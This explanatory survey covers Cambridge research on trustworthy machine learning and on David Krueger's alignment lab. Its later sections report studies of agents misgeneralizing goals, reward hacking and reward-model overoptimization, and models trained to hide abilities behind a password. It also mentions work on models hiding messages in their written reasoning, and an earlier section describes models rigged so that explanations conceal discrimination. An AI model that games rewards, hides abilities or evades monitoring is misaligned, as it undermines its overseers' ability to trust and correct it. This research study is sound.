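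In his lecture, Weller said that different people need different explanations. A developer wants to know when a system will fail. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to understand that one decision well enough to challenge it, and a regulator investigating a crash may need a full record of the system's last few seconds.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues including Weller, found that most of the explanation tools organisations used helped engineers debug their own models rather than inform the people affected by the decisions. The study drew on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and around 30 described how their organisations had used them. The most common type of tool scored how much each input had contributed to a prediction.

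The interviews suggested several reasons. Explanations often disagreed with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern, and some took too long to compute while a customer waited. At some organisations, executives had promoted explanation, but it had become a formality. Most of the organisations that described using the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in openness than the average company. The interviews predate today's language models, and practice may have changed since.

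Explanations can also mislead. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), again with Weller, altered a trained model so that many popular explanation methods gave false scores, while its accuracy barely changed. The altered model could discriminate on a sensitive feature without the explanations revealing it.

For example, some methods measure an input's importance by how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. Suppose a model codes men as 0 and women as 1, and gives them loan scores of 0.8 and 0.3, with a sudden drop halfway between 0 and 1. The score is flat near 0 and 1, so the method assigns sex an importance of zero, even though changing an applicant from male to female lowers the score by 0.5.

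An auditor who relies on such explanations could therefore approve an unfair model, especially if the company under audit supplies the explanations. Comparing outcomes between groups and rerunning cases with the sensitive feature switched is safer. This requires access to the model, and rerunning cases won't reveal discrimination through related features such as postcodes. The experiment showed that deception is feasible but didn't show that companies practise it.

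### CLUE: explaining uncertainty

The group's Bayesian tradition contributed most directly to trustworthiness through Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, including Weller and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) introduced the method. When a Bayesian neural network is unsure about a case, CLUE finds the smallest change to the input that would make the network confident. For example, if a network is unsure whether a patient should have a treatment, a doctor could see which of the patient's details made the network unsure.

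A direct search over all possible inputs can produce nonsense, such as an applicant aged −10. CLUE avoids this with an autoencoder, the pair of networks that Hernández-Lobato had used to design molecules. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the original input x₀ into a short list of numbers, z.
2. The decoder turns z back into a realistic input x, and the Bayesian network gives its uncertainty H(x).
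3. The algorithm adjusts z to make H(x) + d(x, x₀) as small as possible, where d is the distance from the original input.
4. When the total stops falling, or after 35 rounds, the program highlights the features that changed most.

Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a distance of 0.4, and another has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a distance of 0.6. CLUE selects the first because its total is lower (0.6 against 0.7), even though the network's prediction is less uncertain for the second.

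The researchers tested CLUE on graduate students in machine learning. Each question showed one case that made the network uncertain and another that did not, and the students had to predict whether the network would be certain about a third case. Half of the 18 questions were about law school results and half were about reoffending. Four groups of ten students took different versions of the survey, which varied only in how the researchers had picked the certain case.

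| How the researchers picked the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE generated it | 82.22% |
| A person chose a similar real case | 62.22% |
| At random | 61.67% |
| A simple linear method generated it | 52.78% |

Guessing would get about 50% right, so the linear explanations were almost useless. CLUE did much better, with 148 of 180 answers correct against 112 for the next best version. But the statistical tests treated all the answers as independent, even though each student gave 18. The study also tested only whether machine learning students could predict a network's confidence, so it doesn't show that CLUE would help a doctor or judge make better decisions.

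In automated tests, a method that changes only selected features did better than CLUE on the law school data, which have four features, while CLUE did better on images of digits with 784 pixels. CLUE also depends on a good autoencoder, because a poor one introduces changes unrelated to the network's uncertainty.

### People reasoning with language models

Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) extended this interest in users to language models in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*. The team, which included Weller and Miri Zilka, built CheckMate, a platform on which people worked through undergraduate-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4 without knowing which model they were using. Participants rated each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness, which produced a dataset of 261 interactions.

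Ratings for correctness and helpfulness usually rose together, but not always. One response scored only 2 for correctness because it contained several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it had the outline of a correct proof and named a useful theorem. Some fully correct responses scored only 3 for helpfulness, for instance when they were too long. An ordinary benchmark, which marks only the final answer, would not measure this difference. People with little experience of AI tended to paste in the whole problem, while experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step.

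The results for the models themselves are now out of date. One of the experts, William Hart, found that GPT-4 was often limited by its school-level algebra. Two years later, *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) described a growing number of papers in which mathematicians had obtained new results with AI, and cited Donald Knuth's report that Claude had solved an open problem. As models improve, how people work with them matters more, because users will find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

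Collins and Weller later addressed that question in a commentary on "thought partners", AI systems that people reason with instead of giving them narrow tasks. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of risk, with examples from medicine and government.

| Level | Risks from how the system performs | Risks from how people use it |
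|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Generic advice, such as steering a doctor towards diseases that are rare locally | Unclear responsibility for a joint misdiagnosis |
| One person over time | Manipulation, such as nudging an official towards policies that benefit the developer | Loss of skill, such as a doctor who can no longer form a diagnosis alone |
| Society | Fragility, such as an outage that disrupts central banks | Uniform thinking, such as officials who all use one model and overlook local needs |

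Oktar and colleagues suggested testing professionals at regular intervals, with and without the AI, to see whether their own reasoning was getting worse. The commentary identifies risks but contains no experiments to show how common they are. Other research has begun to test them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) found in an essay-writing experiment that AI help improved quality, and that two assistants with different roles preserved a wider range of ideas than one did. This supports Oktar and colleagues' suggestion that a system should vary its role, for example by sometimes playing devil's advocate.

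### When the aims conflict

A common objection to the label "trustworthy" is that it groups aims that can conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that researchers need to study these aims together. Weller's papers provide examples. The fairness experiments showed that parity can reduce accuracy. Transparency can also do harm, because a convincing but false explanation can hide discrimination. Bhatt and colleagues warned that even an accurate explanation can threaten privacy, because outsiders may be able to use it to reconstruct information about the people in the training data.

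The work on thought partners has the same difficulty. Oktar and colleagues noted that good evaluation may require collecting more data on professionals, which would reduce their privacy, and that efforts to prevent uniform thinking could become a way of controlling thought. They wanted experts and the people affected to weigh such trade-offs case by case.

The objection applies most strongly to certifying a system as trustworthy with a single score, because the score would hide the choice between aims. It applies less to the research, which has helped to identify the conflicts. The aims also don't always conflict. For example, CLUE made a network's uncertainty more useful by explaining it.

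### A permanent post in responsible machine learning

Weller's research drew on fellowships and on money from the Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Trust. In July 2025 the university advertised a permanent post in the area (University of Cambridge, *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning*, 2025). The Department of Engineering shares the post with the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes CFI. The appointee's research could cover ethics, AI safety, fairness or explanation, and the duties included teaching engineers on the machine learning master's course and AI ethics students at CFI.

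The university appointed Zilka, who was already a research fellow in the group. Her University of Cambridge profile, *Miri Zilka*, gives February 2026 as her start date. She trained as a physicist and worked on fairness at the University of Sussex before coming to Cambridge. Her research is on criminal justice and social care, where people cannot opt out and a wrong prediction can change their lives.

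## What did David Krueger's AI safety lab do at Cambridge?

David Krueger, an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL) from June 2021 to September 2024, was more worried about future AI systems than Weller and Zilka, who mostly study systems that people already use. On his CBL page, he said he was broadly interested in any work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. His lab studied deep learning and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Its best-known papers are about two kinds of alignment failure, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward or exploits a faulty reward.

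In *David Krueger*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Krueger called AI safety a global coordination challenge in which technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" role.

### Money and computers

The lab's known funders were philanthropists concerned about AI risk, while companies and research councils paid for most of the group's other work. The first grant, $200,000 for salaries and computing, came from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to its grant report *May 2021* (2021). The fund hoped that a lab at a leading university would attract AI researchers with no links to the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety recruited heavily. It also hoped that Krueger would change the thinking of senior colleagues.

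The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a further $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first $120,000 was to go back to the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two grants together were worth $1.08 million if Tallinn paid in full. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years. This was a lot of money for a new lecturer, comparable to the group's larger individual awards.

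Computers were scarcer. CBL had about two GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) per student, spread over many small servers and workstations. A student there told the Long-Term Future Fund that the shortage limited experiments and wasted time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, a later summary by the same grantmaking team, describes this as a shortage in Krueger's own lab. But the Long-Term Future Fund's original report, which is more reliable on this point, describes CBL before he arrived.

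### Goal misgeneralization

A trained agent can stay competent in a new setting but pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had brought the researchers together, and they released their first version in May 2021, before Krueger started at Cambridge. Krueger joined the project afterwards, proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the writing. Lauro Langosco became his doctoral student.

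The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without collecting the coin.

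Several further tests narrowed down what it had learned:

- **Chance contact.** An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the team worked out how often it would have touched an invisible one. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this comparison predicted, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.
- **More varied training.** Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.
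- **A wall the agent could walk through.** The agent reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. It had therefore learned to go right, not to go to the wall.
- **The agent's own estimates.** Part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference.

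The agent's two parts had learned different wrong targets. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, but the part that chose the moves went straight past it.

The same thing happened in other games. The team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The team rewarded another agent for opening chests and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected them all before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

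It is debatable whether such an agent has a "goal" at all. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent merely has a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues proposed to settle such cases by comparing two explanations of a path τ. Under one, an agent is pursuing some reward. Under the other, a "device" is following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. Averaging over many possible rewards gives p_agt(τ), and averaging over many possible rules gives p_dev(τ). The policy, meaning the agent's way of choosing actions, has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting but, on average,

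p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

This is Bayesian model comparison, which the group had long used, applied to behaviour. On a small grid, the researchers tested paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The paths had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so they were about 8 million times as probable if an agent produced them. For a policy that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route, the test gave only a 7% probability of an agent.

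But the researchers constructed those paths themselves instead of taking them from a trained network, and the calculation is too large for a game like CoinRun, where the evidence is purely behavioural. Langosco and colleagues said that the agent appears to pursue another reward, but did not claim that it plans.

The distinction matters for safety because a system that plans could find new ways to reach a wrong goal, while one acting from habit would break down. In a later project from Krueger's lab, Anwar, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and others reported in 2025 some evidence that a different game-playing agent formed internal plans and that these plans controlled its actions, although nobody had built planning into it. This makes "goal" a reasonable word for some trained networks, but it doesn't show whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or a habit.

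The original result has held up. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that an agent trained with coins at varied positions in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported success with a method that used no rewards for coins in new positions, although the agent kept learning in the new levels. The failure is therefore fixable in this game, where researchers know which feature to vary. It is harder to fix in a system trained on real data, because its developers may not know which features happened to coincide.

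### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent scored badly on it. Reward hacking is the opposite failure, in which an agent scores well on a proxy, or stand-in, for success while doing worse on the true measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Krueger and Joar Skalse, who was at Oxford, contributed equally to the paper.

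Let J₁(π) be the true value of a policy π and J₂(π) its value according to the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise it is unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can reduce the true value. The table shows three policies and two possible proxies.

| Policy | True value | Hackable proxy | Unhackable proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
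| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Moving from C to B raises the hackable proxy's score from 2 to 3 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2. The other proxy gives B and C the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes safe. Suppose a robot can clean three equally important rooms. A proxy reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that covers only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

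The main theorem covers much larger sets of policies. It assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that one can adjust the probabilities of actions slightly in any direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

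The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Suppose the true value is x, the frequency of one action, and the proxy is x + 0.1y, where y is the frequency of another. If a small change in policy lowers x by 0.01 and raises y by 0.2, the true value falls by 0.01 and the proxy rises by 0.01. If the two sets of weights rank policies differently, any open set of policies contains a harmful change of this kind. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they contain an open set too.

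Skalse and colleagues proved a less restrictive second theorem for finite sets of policies, in which every true reward has a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it. Their statement of this theorem omitted a condition. In a minor correction, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that it fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one straight line. Any reward must then rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant along that line, so the values 1, 2, 2 in the table would be impossible. The 2026 paper also proved the main theorem in a more general way that covers errors in an agent's model of the world as well as in its reward.

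A stronger objection is that the definition is too strict, which Skalse and colleagues partly accepted. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny and training would never reach them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. Their definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it fully gives a lower true value than the reference policy does. In the table, optimising the hackable proxy leads to B. If the proxy met the correlation condition, this would count as hacking if the reference policy were C, but not if it were A.

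Engineers need to know whether training has made the system worse, and Laidlaw's definition is closer to that. The theorem is more useful for showing the limits of what anyone can guarantee. Skalse and colleagues concluded that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should therefore check the resulting policy before they deploy it.

### Reward models, fine-tuning and a research agenda

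Developers of language models often use such a learned reward. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If this second stage goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and Krueger, tested whether using several reward models instead of one reduces this problem.

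The researchers used a larger "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained small reward models to imitate it, optimised answers against them, and checked whether the gold score also rose. They combined the small models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 8 and 1, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average (6 against 5), but the second has the higher lowest score (5 against 1).

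One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest score. Neither cautious method overoptimised, and they improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. Simple averaging still failed when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but removing it also required a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours, or roughly a month, on a single A100 chip, which shows why the shortage of GPUs mattered.

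The method uses disagreement between models to measure uncertainty, much like the group's earlier work on neural networks. It can't detect a mistake that all the models share, because they won't disagree. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the original problem and obtained a similar benefit with less computation, using three output layers on one shared network instead of three separate models.

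Krueger also worked with Samyak Jain and others on how fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task, changes the model internally. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used small models and artificial tasks so that the researchers knew which abilities each model had. In one case, accuracy on the old task fell from 99.9% to 10.8%, while accuracy on the new one rose from about 5% to 98.9%. The researchers found that fine-tuning had usually added only a thin "wrapper" over the old ability, and that a little more training could bring it back.

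The models also learned shortcuts. When every fine-tuning example contained a misleading clue to the answer, one model scored 100% on tests that included the clue and 1.9% on tests that didn't. This resembles CoinRun, where the coin's position was the misleading clue.

The wrapper result suggests that fine-tuning may hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Krasheninnikov, another of Krueger's students, studied a related question with him and others in *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024). They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few good examples were often enough to recover it.

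The lab's broadest publication was *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which Anwar wrote with 41 co-authors. It sets out 18 challenges and over 200 research questions in more than 150 pages, covering how the models work, how developers build and deploy them, and how they affect society. Because it is a survey and an agenda, its value depends on whether other researchers work on its questions. Anwar has recently studied whether people can monitor the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer, including whether a model could hide messages in it.

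### Influence functions

The lab's interests and the group's older methods overlapped most in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), which Bruno Mlodozeniec wrote with Krueger, Turner and others. An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but would take an enormous amount of computation. The estimates could help a safety researcher trace a harmful output to its source, or show an artist whether an image generator relied on their work.

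Let θ be the parameters after training on N examples, gᵢ the gradient of the loss on example i, and H the curvature of the average loss. Without example i, the parameters would be approximately

θ + H⁻¹gᵢ/N

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, set to the average of the data 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. With a loss of half the squared error, H = 1 and the gradient for the third example is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would change θ to 3 − 3/3 = 2, but the true value is 1.5. The estimate is poor because one example is a third of the data, and it improves as N grows.

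For a network with a million parameters, the curvature matrix H has a trillion entries, far too many to invert directly. Bayesian researchers already knew this problem, because the Laplace approximation, a common approximation to the posterior, uses the inverse of the same matrix to measure uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and his co-authors took an established way of breaking the matrix into smaller pieces and adapted it to diffusion models. Their method generally predicted the effects of retraining a model without some of its data better than earlier methods did.

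### Public work and departure

Krueger became more involved in policy in 2023. By his own account, he initiated the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published that May. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Also that year, Krueger was a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI taskforce, now the AI Security Institute.

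Krueger left Cambridge in September 2024 for the University of Montreal, where he had done his doctorate, and its partner institute Mila. CIFAR's *David Krueger* dates his research chair there to 2025. That year he also founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from his university post for 2026 and is not taking new students. His campaigning fits his earlier view that research would not be decisive, though it doesn't explain why he left.

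### What remained in Cambridge

Some of Krueger's students stayed, and Turner was already co-supervising two of them. Mlodozeniec began his doctorate under Turner and Krueger in January 2023, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), and he also lists Schölkopf as a supervisor. Krasheninnikov names Krueger and Turner as his supervisors and continued to publish with both into 2025. Anwar, whose page includes work from 2026, describes himself as a final-year student in CBL and still names Krueger as his supervisor. Nitarshan Rajkumar, another student, names Huszár and Krueger in an undated profile. Bush, a former research assistant in the lab, is now a doctoral student at Oxford.

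The Long-Term Future Fund had hoped that Krueger would influence senior colleagues, and there are signs that he did. Weller and Krueger co-wrote a 2023 paper on the harms of increasingly autonomous algorithms. In 2025 Turner co-wrote a paper with Krasheninnikov and Krueger on how language models represent the order in which they learned things. But either professor might have worked on such subjects without him.

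Nobody in the group appears to have taken over from Krueger in leading alignment research. Turner works mainly on other topics, and Weller studies a much wider range of questions about trust. Zilka's post allows her to research AI safety, but that isn't her main subject. Krueger's remaining students have supervisors, but a new applicant who wanted to work mainly on alignment would have no obvious person to approach.
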